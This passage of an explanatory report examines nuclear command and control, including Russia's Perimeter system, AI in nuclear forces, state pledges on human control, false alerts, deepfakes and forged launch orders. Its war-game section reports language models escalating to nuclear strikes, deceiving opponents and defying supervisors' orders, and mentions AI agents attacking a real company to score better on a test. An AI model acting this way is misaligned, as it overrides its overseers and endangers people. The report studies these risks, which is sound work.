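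According to the chapter, the original plan did include an automatic launch, but the Soviet Union rejected this and "by all indications" never deployed it. Blair may have heard about a design that its makers had abandoned or changed, which would explain the conflict, but he interviewed people who had operated the system as well as its designers. Counting sources doesn't settle the matter, because they overlap. The chapter says that its fullest source is a book Blair published in 1995, and that almost no information about Russian nuclear command is public.

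A human decision at the end seems more likely, because the chapter gives a believable reason for the change: the designers worried that nobody could stop the automatic version once it was running. But the officer in the bunker may be a weak safeguard. In 1983 Petrov could call his superiors and tell them the alarm was false, whereas Perimeter's officer would have nobody to call, instruments indicating that Moscow had been destroyed, and the leader's permission to fire.

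Soviet designers also used a computer's output to prevent launches. According to the chapter, the leader could not issue a launch order until the early-warning system had produced a "missile attack" signal. To launch a first strike, before any such signal, the leader and the defence minister would both have to order the staff to generate it by hand. This kept the leader from starting a nuclear war alone, which nothing in the American system prevents. It also made the warning system more important, since a false signal would remove that restriction.

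### Could an attacker set it off by cutting communications?

In 2009 Jason Fritz, in *Hacking Nuclear Command and Control*, a paper for an international disarmament commission, suggested that attackers might turn Perimeter against its owners. According to his summary, the system was designed to launch automatically if it could not reach the Soviet leadership, and the design did not account for terrorists blocking communications to trigger it. This flaw would be alarming because attackers could cause a launch by disrupting a network, which is much easier than commanding a weapon.

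Later in the paper, Fritz describes a much harder task. The attackers would need to create a crisis serious enough for officials to switch Perimeter on, and then make it falsely register a strike that had wiped out the leadership. He admits this is "not an easy task", though he thinks spying on officials' computers could help.

The reported conditions support the cautious version. Cutting off all communication with the leader would meet only one of them, and even that would be difficult, because the Soviet Union expected a nuclear-armed enemy to attack its communications and built many backup channels. The attackers would also have to falsify readings from sensors that respond to physical effects of an explosion, and they could do nothing until the leader had given authorisation. If an officer takes the final step, they would have to deceive that officer too.

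Fritz is also probably wrong that the designers overlooked the problem. Under the plan they rejected, Perimeter would have launched its rockets unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. Once the leader had switched the system on, an attacker might have caused a nuclear war just by blocking that order. According to the chapter, the designers abandoned the automatic mode because they feared that an order to stop might fail. Fritz based his description largely on a 1993 newspaper article that reported Blair's findings, so he was describing the more automatic version.

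The danger would be much greater in a war that was already close to becoming nuclear. The leader might already have given the authorisation, and a single nuclear explosion from any source could set off the sensors and break communications. An attacker who kept the links down would make it harder for surviving leaders to report that they were alive. Analysts at RAND, the American research organisation, identify three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear conflict: a false reading by Dead Hand, a false alarm in the early-warning system, and the escalation of a conventional war near Russia's borders. Blair thought that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch by Perimeter, but that it clearly rose in a crisis.

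Perimeter still exists, as far as outsiders can tell. Thompson's contacts told him in 2009 that it was in place but not on hair-trigger alert.

### Where AI has entered nuclear command

Governments say little about how they use AI in their nuclear forces. The clearest American evidence is a Pentagon plan, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, to link US forces on land, at sea, in the air and in space. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, describe the plan in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. AI would take in and organise information so that commanders could decide faster. One of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and control with the rest.

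Isabelle Williams's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in September 2026, says that AI already supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and advice to decision-makers across the nuclear enterprise. It doesn't name a system or a country, and its examples come from conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, says that AI is improving warning and targeting but also brings new weaknesses. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* describes AI as starting to creep into command and early warning.

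These sources agree on the direction, but an outsider can't tell from them how far any country has gone. A program that sorts satellite images for analysts and one that counts incoming missiles for a president would both count as AI in the nuclear enterprise, but the second would matter far more. Defensive uses are less controversial. For example, a government could use AI to search its own nuclear command systems for flaws, and a mistake in that search would be unlikely to frighten anyone into a launch.

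### What governments have promised

The best-known promise came in November 2024, when President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was only a statement, with no means of checking whether either leader kept to it. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects similar statements from other states.

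| State | Main statements | What they promise |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National report, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Britain | AI strategy, June 2022 | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times |
| France | Joint paper with Britain and the United States, August 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
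| China | Statement with the United States, November 2024; white paper, November 2025 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons; human responsibility for weapons systems that use AI |
| Russia | National report, 2026 | A decisive role for human judgement, with strict oversight by the top leadership |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | Human control of decisions about nuclear weapons |
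| Pakistan | Comment to the United Nations | Support for meaningful human control, and a call for all nuclear states to endorse it |

The association lists no commitment from Israel or North Korea.

The joint paper by Britain, France and the United States covers actions that inform a decision, so it appears to require people to help judge whether a warning is real. Biden and Xi's statement covers only the decision, so a country could let AI detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response without breaking it, as long as a person approved the launch.

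American law is narrower still. A section of the defence act for the 2025 financial year says US policy is that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. This covers the later steps of the launch chain, where crews check codes and turn keys, but not the advice a president receives beforehand. The Trump administration did promise human involvement at that earlier stage in its May 2026 report.

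It is also unclear whether any of these statements would rule out Perimeter. In the version with an officer in a bunker, a person takes the final step. Even in Blair's version, the leadership has to activate the system in advance, and Russia could call that the decisive human judgement. Russia has also opposed using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't define it. This position suits a country with a system like Perimeter, but the objection is fair. According to the Arms Control Association, states had not agreed on any definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations by July 2026, and the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to enforce the principle of human control.

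Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear state would keep its word. They cite Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, as a precedent, and expect automation to tempt weaker states falling behind. The same reasoning led to Perimeter, since a state that fears losing its leaders and communications in the first minutes of a war has the most to gain from a system that can work without them.

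A few Americans have drawn the same conclusion for their own country. In 2019, the analysts Lowther and McGiffin argued that new weapons such as hypersonic missiles leave too little time to respond, and that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz, *Out of the Loop*, 2025). Hardly any scholars agree, and even researchers who are fairly optimistic about AI in nuclear forces want people to keep the launch decision.

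### Advice that nobody has time to check

Williams argues that keeping a person in charge is not enough. If leaders learn what is happening from AI-generated assessments, she says, it is unclear what meaningful human control consists of. AI may also speed up a crisis until people have to rely on it to keep up. In *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, the Arms Control Association likewise calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient".

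Part of this problem predates AI, since presidents have always had to trust other people's summaries of what the machines detected. But officers recognised the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 partly because information from separate sensors or other command posts contradicted their screens. If software combined all the sensor data into one confident assessment and sent it to everybody, officers would no longer see such contradictions unless they still had access to the original data and time to check it.

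Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of how its weapons might be used by accident or without authorization. Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test it adequately. She doubts that either assumption holds for AI.

Schwartz and Horowitz summarise a serious case for giving computers a part in the launch decision. AI can process far more data in a few minutes than a person can, so it might recognise both false alarms and real attacks sooner, which would give leaders more time to think. A system that had correctly identified the Norwegian rocket within seconds in 1995 would have spared Yeltsin a frightening few minutes. Such a system might also make a surprise attack less attractive, because the attacker could not count on the other side missing it.

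It would be difficult to prove that such a system works. NORAD's officers held 3,703 routine conferences about odd data in 1979 and the first half of 1980, and none of the events was an attack. An AI system that judged them all and mistook only one in 1,000 for an attack would have raised two or three false alarms a year. With one mistake in 10,000, it would have raised one every four years. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate was no worse than one in 10,000, engineers would need to test it on about 30,000 such events without a mistake, which would take 12 years at NORAD's rate. They could use simulated events to go faster, but only if the simulations resembled the strange cases that cause false alarms.

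Testing whether it would recognise a real attack is harder. There has never been a nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to train it on their own idea of what one looks like. The Soviet Union tried something similar with VRYAN, a computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. As Schwartz and Horowitz recount, Soviet officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. Its biased results contributed to the scare of November 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer.

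People also tend to trust computers too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Petrov distrusted a warning system he knew well. An officer whose software had been right for ten years would have less reason to doubt it. AI would be most useful as an additional check that can cast doubt on an alarm. It would be most dangerous if it replaced one of the independent sensors or the officer who compares them.

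### Automated threats

States might also automate their weapons to frighten other states. Schwartz and Horowitz compare a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window will probably win, because the other driver knows that the first can no longer swerve. A leader who threatens nuclear war over a small country may be bluffing, since carrying out the threat would be suicidal, but that would not stop a computer programmed to carry it out.

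They tested this idea on British members of parliament and two representative samples of the British public. All participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warns NATO countries not to take certain kinds of military action to help. The researchers randomly varied the warning. Some participants read an ambiguous threat that didn't explicitly mention nuclear use, while others read an explicit nuclear threat, either under human control or to be carried out by an automated system. Participants then said how likely they thought Russia was to use nuclear weapons if NATO ignored the warning, and whether Britain should give in. Because the warnings were assigned at random, differences in the answers should come from the wording of the threat rather than from who read it.

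Explicit nuclear threats were both more believable and more effective than ambiguous ones. The extra effect of automation was less clear. There was some evidence in all three groups that people took automated threats more seriously than explicit threats under human control, but the paper describes this evidence as "somewhat inconsistent". Automated threats also had drawbacks for Russia. Compared with an ambiguous threat, they made the public see Russia as more dangerous, favour higher military spending and support nuclear disarmament less. Members of the public thought an accidental launch more likely when a computer was in charge, but the MPs did not.

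Including MPs strengthens the study, because most surveys of this kind ask only ordinary citizens, who never have to answer a nuclear threat. But MPs reading a page about Estonia face none of the pressure of a real crisis, and most will never be present when ministers decide how to respond. Respondents also learn from the survey that the automated system exists, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemy that the system was on and that nobody could secretly turn it off. The Soviet Union hid its roughly similar system, so it gave up any advantage from its enemies knowing about it. The experiment therefore gives a reason why a reckless leader might want to automate a threat, but only weak evidence that it would work.

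### Language models playing national leaders

Researchers have also tested how AI models behave as national leaders. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, which Fujimoto and Benz summarise, five language models played military and foreign policy decision-makers for rival countries. They could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. All five tended to escalate at first, sometimes suddenly. They chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, and nuclear strikes were rare, but most of the models launched some. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Some used nuclear weapons against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not solve the problem.

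The most widely reported study is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. The two countries were fictional and loosely based on the Cold War, with one ahead in technology but weaker militarily, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. The crises included a contest over scarce resources, a standoff over territory and an alliance breaking up, according to Payne's essay *Shall we play a game?* (2026), named after the computer's question in *WarGames*.

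The models played 21 games and wrote about 780,000 words explaining their choices. They reasoned about what their opponent believed and tried to deceive it by signalling one intention and acting on another. Claude had the highest win rate, at 67%.

News reports disagreed about the main result. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, which would be 20 out of 21. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) said that they threatened nuclear strikes in 95%. Belshaw's *It's so over*, a blog post about Payne's own summary, says that the models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, in almost all the games and threatened to use strategic ones, which destroy cities, in three quarters. This agrees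 with Axios, so the models probably did use nuclear weapons in nearly every game, mostly short of an all-out exchange.

Chance can't explain a result of 20 out of 21. But the 21 games involved only three models, so they are closer to repeated tests of three players than to single tests of 21. The study had also not been peer-reviewed when Live Science reported on it. The site's statement that escalation was "unavoidable" goes too far, because the models selected escalation in a game that offered it as an option.

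The larger problem is that the game differs from real command in almost every important way. Each model was told to act as a leader in a nuclear crisis, in a game that one side would win. Its training data included a great deal of fiction and strategic theory in which such crises end in nuclear war, and it may simply have continued the story. A bad choice destroyed no real city, no defence secretary argued with the model, and no crew could refuse its orders. These were also general-purpose models that anyone could use, and no government has proposed letting one of them decide whether to launch.

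It is also hard to say whether people would have been more careful. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a set of war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in which military officers, officials and academics from around the world played through a crisis. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups that had a cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command chose to launch a nuclear attack. That is far below 95%, but the rules and the crisis were different, so a fair comparison would need people and models to play the same game.

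Payne's results came from a game, but that is less reassuring than it was before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked a real company to do better on a test. The results also matter for a more likely use of these models, drawing up options for human planners. A model that treats a tactical nuclear strike as an ordinary move might list one without much comment, and a leader with six minutes to decide might choose it. Researchers could test for this by making models advisers instead of leaders. They could show the models the confused data from past false alarms mixed with simulated attacks, and count how often the advice would have pushed an officer towards the wrong conclusion.

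## False orders and hoaxes that reached real recipients

Recipients of false official messages have reacted very differently. In 1971 most of the American broadcasters who received a mistaken emergency order did not fully obey it, though it carried a valid code word. In 2018 an officer in Hawaii mistook a drill for an attack and warned the whole state that a missile was coming. The one case below that involves a launch order, on Okinawa in 1962, depends on one airman's disputed memory.

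### The disputed launch order on Okinawa

John Bordne was a missile mechanic on the Japanese island of Okinawa, where the US Air Force kept nuclear-armed Mace cruise missiles. He says his crew received a coded order to fire in the early hours of 28 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis. The Japanese news agency Kyodo made the story public in 2015 in *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*, which presented it as the testimony of several veterans.

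Bordne gave a fuller account to Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the American military. A major at Kadena Air Base sent the order to at least four crews, each with four missiles. Bordne's crew confirmed the code, and the captain, William Bassett, opened a pouch containing keys and a list of targets. Only one of their four missiles was aimed at the Soviet Union, and the crew could not see why a war with the Soviet Union should involve other countries. A lieutenant at another site was going ahead with the launch, so Bassett sent two airmen with pistols to stop him. Bordne suggested the major might have made a mistake, since the major hadn't sounded upset. Bassett asked the major to confirm the order or withdraw it, and within seconds the major, now very nervous, told everyone to stand down.

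In this version, a real officer sent the order by mistake over the proper channel, so checking the code could not expose the error.

The evidence against Bordne is strong. Six other airmen who served at the Okinawa sites during the crisis told Stars and Stripes they did not believe him. One of them, Gene Stirewalt, belonged to a team that reviewed the crews' work, and said his team would have been "neck-deep" in the investigation of any near-launch. Air Force historians found no record of one. Kyodo's reporter said an unnamed member of Bordne's own crew had clearly confirmed the story. But when Stars and Stripes found the man, he said he had been in the power room and had known nothing about a launch order until Bordne told him more than 50 years later.

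George Mindling, who worked on Mace missiles in Germany and co-wrote a history of the programme, left Bordne's story out of his book because he couldn't verify it. *Near Nuclear Launch* (Mindling, 2025) quotes a former Okinawa launch officer, Carlo Croce, who says the crews had no launch keys and did not know their targets. Croce arrived in 1965, and procedures could have changed by then. But Dave Cooper, who served on an Okinawa crew in 1962, also told Stars and Stripes that Bordne could not have known the targets. Their accounts seriously weaken the story, because the target list was the crew's main reason for doubting the order.

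Mindling accepts that Bordne's shift may still have been unusual, and Larry Havemann, another sceptical veteran, thought the crew might have misinterpreted a message. Scott Sagan, the Stanford political scientist, told Stars and Stripes that the lack of a record would not disprove the story, because organisations sometimes cover up embarrassing events. Mindling also wants researchers to find out whether the Okinawa missiles had permissive action links by then. If they did, the crew could not have armed its warheads without a code from outside.

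It is easier to believe that a crew received a confusing message on a tense night than that armed airmen held another crew at gunpoint. Without better evidence, the story can't show how a real crew would treat a false launch order that passed its checks.

### A valid code word in 1971

False orders to broadcasters are much better documented. On 20 February 1971 a teletype operator was supposed to send the weekly test of the American emergency broadcast system. He ran the wrong tape, which sent radio and television stations an order to stop their programmes immediately and announce that the government had interrupted them. The order gave no reason, and it included the code word "HATEFULNESS", which marked it as authentic.

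By one estimate, only 20% of the stations that received the order followed the procedure completely. Many assumed it was a mistake because it arrived at the time of the usual test. Others cancelled the emergency early or could not find their instructions. Several went off the air, as the procedure required of them.

The broadcasters who ignored the order were right, but by the same reasoning they would have ignored a genuine warning sent at the hour of the weekly test.

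The authentication code word had helped the false order look genuine, and it also delayed the correction. A cancellation needed a different code word, but the first cancellation repeated "HATEFULNESS". The false emergency officially ended after 40 minutes and six cancellations that were wrong or badly formatted.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, suspended the use of code words within a week. Until December 1972, news agency staff had to check any national emergency order with the White House communications centre before passing it on. This added about a minute, which a broadcaster can easily spare but a president deciding on a nuclear launch might not.

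### The Hawaii missile alert

On 13 January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency gave the incoming shift a surprise drill. Wiley (2018) reconstructed the morning for the FCC in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*. At 8:05 the supervisor telephoned the three officers on duty, pretending to be US Pacific Command, the military headquarters for the region, and played a recording. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but wrongly included "this is not a drill", a line from the script for a real attack.

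The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that he had heard that line but not the word "exercise". At 8:07 he selected a live alert from a menu and clicked "yes" at a confirmation prompt, which also appeared for tests. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency January 13, 2018 False Alert* quotes the message sent across the state: "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL."

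He refused to speak to the FCC, so its investigators had only his written statement. He may have said he believed in the attack to excuse a careless click, but he correctly remembered the misplaced line in the recording. The FCC's final report accepted that he had meant to send a real alert, according to *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019), a study by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

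His colleagues in the room had heard the same recording and understood that it was a drill. He could have found out by asking them, but the agency's rules did not require him to. McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because only one person believed the attack was real. The agency now requires two officers to approve every alert and test.

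This is good evidence for the two-person rule, provided the second person hears the message directly. A second officer would have helped because the others had listened to the recording and reached their own conclusion. If they had only heard the first officer shout that a missile was coming, they might have approved the alert. The supervisor who could have stopped the first officer was elsewhere, having misunderstood which shift the drill was for.

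Pacific Command already knew that there was no missile when the agency's director contacted it at 8:10. The agency stopped further transmission at 8:12, but this did not remove the alert from anyone's phone or tell people that they were safe. It announced the mistake on social media at 8:20. The governor repeated the announcement four minutes later, after a delay because he did not know his Twitter password. The correction went out over the alert system at 8:45, 38 minutes after the false alarm. The agency had never planned for a false alarm, so its staff had to work out which type of message to send and telephone federal officials to agree on it.

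In 1971 people at the stations decided whether to carry out the order, but in 2018 most broadcasters' equipment relayed the alert automatically within seconds. McGinnis told the senators that neither broadcasters nor phone companies had any discretion to question an alert. Some stations did not relay it, but only because their equipment wasn't set to forward such messages, and the FCC understood that this was being fixed. Automatic forwarding gets real warnings to people faster, but it also means that no one at the station checks whether an alert is false before it goes out.

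### What people in Hawaii did

Many people tried to check the alert. Murthy and colleagues studied 14,530 original Twitter posts, 5,880 from the 38 minutes before the correction and the rest from the 38 minutes after it. Before the correction, some users asked whether the threat was real or why it wasn't on the news. Others passed on the warning or wrote to loved ones. So many people telephoned the emergency agency that some calls did not get through, which shows that a channel for checking messages can fail when many people need it at once.

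After the correction, Twitter users wrote that they had not known how to take shelter and asked how they could trust the next alert. Their posts may not reflect what most people in Hawaii did that morning. The researchers also had to judge the tone of each post and could have mistaken a joke for fear.

Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, told Congress that this "cry of 'wolf'" had damaged the credibility of emergency messages. An attacker who wanted people to ignore a real warning could first send several false ones.

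### Why some false messages work

In February 2005 an emergency alert sent by mistake in parts of Connecticut called for the immediate evacuation of the entire state. Later studies found that residents did not leave, and most often changed the channel or looked for confirmation elsewhere. Leaving home is expensive and disruptive, and people had time to check whether anyone else was reporting a disaster.

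People who received the Hawaii alert had to do much less: take shelter. Doing so does little harm if the warning is false and may save your life if it is true, so obeying first and checking later was sensible. The officer who sent the alert faced a similar choice. A false alert would frighten people, but wrongly holding one back could leave many to die without warning. His agency had also been practising for a missile attack for months, so the message fitted what he had been trained to expect.

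Firing a nuclear weapon because of a false message would be catastrophic, which ought to make the people asked to do it more cautious. That may explain why Bordne's crew hesitated, if his story is true. But under launch on warning, a leader who believes that enemy missiles will destroy the country's own missiles within minutes may think waiting is just as dangerous, and so see launching as a way to protect the country.

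In February 2013, hackers took over the emergency alert equipment of television stations in several American states and used this official channel to warn viewers that the dead were rising and attacking the living. Local authorities declared it a hoax. The message was too absurd to be convincing, but the hackers could have used the same access to send a believable one.

### Deepfakes and national leaders

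A deepfake is a convincing fake video, image or recording, usually made with AI. It lets a forger imitate a leader without access to an official channel. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) states that nearly any side in a conflict can now make realistic fakes of its opponent's political and military leaders.

Two such fakes appeared during Russia's war in Ukraine. A few weeks after the 2022 invasion, a widely shared video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. In 2023, another fake led people to believe that President Vladimir Putin had interrupted state television to declare a full mobilisation. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025) describes both in a sentence and gives no example of a soldier who acted on either. Ukraine kept fighting. Surrender is a drastic step, and soldiers could check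 with their commanders before taking it.

Forgers have also approached officials directly. Baig, a researcher at the Centre for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad, describes how someone imitated the voice of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, to try to get information from his counterparts. A request for information is much less drastic than an order to surrender, so an official might be more willing to grant it without checking.

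Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, fears that a deepfake could convince a leader that an enemy had begun a nuclear attack. Officials trying to verify an attack may look at foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and foreign news as well as satellite data, so a fake could appear in the sources they use to check. Leaders may also trust what they see on their phones over an intelligence report. Dumbacher notes that President Donald Trump sometimes reposts deepfakes, though that does not show that he believed them.

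The way launch orders are sent gives good reason to think that leaders are easier to deceive than launch crews, although Dumbacher does not compare the two. A crew acts on a coded message, and a fake video of the president contains no codes. The president has to judge an enemy's intentions from briefings, telephone calls and news, much of which has no comparable means of authentication.

The main weakness in this argument is that a video can't make missiles appear on a radar screen. During the Hawaii alert, Pacific Command knew there was no missile even while residents were taking shelter. A deepfake of an attack would face the same kind of contrary evidence, unless the attacker had also corrupted the sensors.

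A fake would be more dangerous if something real but ambiguous were already happening. Dumbacher's examples are a Russian missile test that a leader mistakes for the start of an attack, and a Chinese exercise with live weapons that looks like an assault on American allies. In both cases the sensors would be working correctly, and the fake would only have to make a real event seem hostile. By Blair's account, NORAD weighed intelligence about an enemy's intentions alongside its sensor data, so a convincing fake could matter most if it coincided with a faulty sensor.

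Governments can also spread false messages in their own name, and verifying the sender doesn't help in those cases. In October 2022, Russia ran a disinformation campaign about a "dirty bomb", a device that spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Polina Sinovets argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that the campaign, which included deepfakes, risked a war between Russia and NATO.

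Fakes may also cause people to reject true messages. The European Leadership Network warns that nuclear decision-makers will find it harder to trust machine-generated information as deepfakes improve. If one country accidentally launched a missile, its leader might call the other side to explain, and the other side might think the call was fake. The two sides would need to agree before the crisis on a way to authenticate such a call.

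Dumbacher wants participants in emergency conferences to consider only verified and unaltered data. She also suggests that Congress or the president could require consultation with congressional leaders before a nuclear first strike, or set aside time for intelligence staff to validate the information behind the decision. Lewis and colleagues recommend allowing more time for decisions and involving more people in a crisis. The Hawaii case supports both ideas, since talking to a colleague for a few seconds would have prevented the alert.

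A consultation rule that applied only to first strikes would not cover the most dangerous deception, a false warning of attack. A president who believed the warning would think the enemy had already struck, and would regard the launch as retaliation.

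## What a forged launch order would have to get past

A forged launch order would have to reach a crew over a channel the crew trusts, carry the right codes and persuade at least two people to fire. To launch American missiles, it would also need a code that unlocks them. The best-known reported flaw, in a radio transmitter in Maine, would have helped a forger send the order over a trusted channel, but not obtain the codes or persuade the crew. Several analysts therefore think an attacker would do better to forge a warning of an attack and let the president give a real order, though they disagree about who might try it.

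### The transmitter in Maine

According to Blair's 2017 newspaper article, which Asharq Al-Awsat reposted, the Pentagon discovered in the mid-1990s that hackers could have taken control of a naval radio transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to missile submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy was so alarmed that it "radically redesigned procedures". Submarine crews would no longer accept an unexpected launch order unless a second source verified it.

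Blair had been a Minuteman launch officer and knew the command system well, but his information about Maine came from interviews with military officials he didn't name. Other accounts add less support than they seem to. Fritz cites a 2004 report of an "electronic back door" into the Navy's system for broadcasting launch orders, but for the new instructions to crews he cites an earlier article by Blair. Unal and Lewis write, without giving a source, that submarines must surface to validate an order that arrives at an unexpected time. They cite Blair's 2017 article on another point, so this claim may also come from him.

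All these accounts describe a flaw, but none describes anyone using it. In the summary of his paper, Fritz says there is evidence that hackers tried several times to compromise a radio channel to submarines, which is close to the claim that Futter repeats. But in the discussion that follows, Fritz describes only the weakness that the Pentagon found.

Even a hacker in full control of the transmitter would not have had a valid order to send, because the codes come from the Pentagon's command centre and the transmitter only carries the message. The hacker could have blocked genuine orders or sent false ones that the crew should have rejected.

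The Navy may have changed its procedures anyway because American submarines had no lock that needed an outside code. Blair elsewhere dates those locks to 1997, so in the mid-1990s a crew that believed a false message already had everything it needed to fire. The Navy may also have worried that anyone skilled enough to reach the transmitter might get codes as well. Both explanations are guesses, since Blair's article doesn't mention the locks or say whether any codes were at risk.

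A submarine crew can't easily check an order with a second source. Unal and Lewis explain that the Navy can send one-way messages to a submerged boat, but that for a two-way exchange the boat has to surface or put up an antenna in shallow water, which could reveal its position. In peacetime that risk is small compared with the risk of an accidental war. In a crisis it is greater, and the rule about checking may not apply, because both of Blair's accounts limit it to orders that arrive without any build-up. A crew already on alert might fire on the codes alone. Outsiders don't know what counts as a second source, or how the rule changes as tension rises.

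Silo crews could not easily adopt the same rule, because a crew that stopped to look for confirmation might lose its missiles to an incoming attack. The extra check is easiest to apply to the weapons that least need to be fired quickly.

### Guessing, stealing or leaking the codes

Blair also wrote that Minuteman missiles fire as soon as they receive a short stream of computer code, and that they are "indifferent about the code's source". Any lock opens for whoever has the key, so this isn't a flaw in itself, but it means that launch officers protect a missile only as long as every command has to go through them. An intruder who could send commands straight to the silo would bypass the officers, but would still need the code. Such a bypass was part of the worry in 2010, when crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 missiles.

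A short code can be very hard to guess. Anderson recounts in *Nuclear Command and Control* that the codes on American warhead locks grew from four digits to six and eventually to 12. An attacker who tried a million different 12-digit codes would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right one. The Minuteman's launch code is separate from the warhead lock codes, and Blair doesn't say how short it is.

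Stealing a code is more likely to work than guessing one, so designers protect codes even from the people who maintain the weapons. A technician who opens one bomb to change its battery should not learn the universal code that unlocks them all. Anderson explains that designers used a one-way function to derive each weapon's code from the universal code, so that no weapon's code can be used to work out the universal one. Some control devices also destroy themselves if anyone tampers with them. When tests showed that chip fragments a millimetre across could survive the self-destruct explosion, engineers rewrote the software to store each key in two parts, more than a millimetre apart.

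Officials have high confidence in these locks. Anderson quotes an assessment that someone with a stolen weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory still couldn't set it off without the code. That assessment applies to stolen weapons, but on a mounted missile the warhead's lock is already open, and a forged order would have to get past only the separate lock that keeps the crew from firing.

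Once the missile had launched, little else would prevent a detonation. An American warhead detonates only if three conditions hold, which Anderson lists as authorisation, environment and intent. Somebody must have authorised its use, the warhead must sense the conditions it was built for (a missile warhead has to experience zero gravity), and the officer in charge must unambiguously command its use. These conditions protect well against fire, accidents and thieves, but poorly against a forged order. The authorisation would be false, but a crew that believed it would supply the intent, and the flight would supply the environment.

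The obstacles are also not entirely separate, because the same few command centres hold both the authentication codes and the unlock codes. A traitor in the right job might already have access to both sets of codes. In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, a deranged American general orders his bombers to attack the Soviet Union, and their crews accept the order as genuine. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, calls the general "essentially a hacker" who fooled loyal airmen.

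Because of the two-person rule, a real traitor would need an accomplice or a careless colleague. Careless airmen let six live warheads leave North Dakota in 2007. Anderson notes that they had replaced the official checks with their own informal checklist.

A compromised supplier could also help a forger. Unal and Lewis describe computer chips altered during design or manufacture to leak data while appearing to work normally. A chip that leaked codes would be far more useful to a forger than one that failed, but most published concerns about suppliers are about failure. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018), in *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, note that many key weapon components come from secure factories but the command network's components may not. They expect tampering mainly to destroy confidence that the weapons would work, and add that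 a false but believable claim of tampering could do the same.

A saboteur might also weaken a lock by mistake. Blair warned that a country attacking an enemy's nuclear systems could accidentally damage the safeguards against unauthorised launch. Lindsay lists a launch triggered by a glitch in an intruder's software as one way hacking could lead to nuclear war, but rates its plausibility as low.

### Convincing the people on board

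On an American submarine, the captain and the executive officer must both agree that a launch order is valid. People can notice things that a code check can't, such as an order arriving when no crisis is under way. Many American broadcasters doubted the false emergency order of 1971 because of its timing, even though it had a valid code word.

Launch crews may be less inclined to doubt. Blair, who had done the job, called it a "mindless firing drill" (quoted by Fritz). The military trains crews to carry out a valid order within minutes, and a crew that stopped to argue about politics would undermine deterrence. Both officers check the same message against the same codes, so if the codes were stolen, the second officer would have no more reason than the first to object. Tests with realistic false orders would provide the best evidence of how crews would respond, but any nuclear state has good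 reason to keep the results secret.

Britain relies more heavily on its crews, and its submarines carry no permissive action links or equivalent. A forger would not need an unlock code but would have to convince more people. According to Fritz, only the captain can reach the firing trigger, and only after two other officers unlock two safes with their keys.

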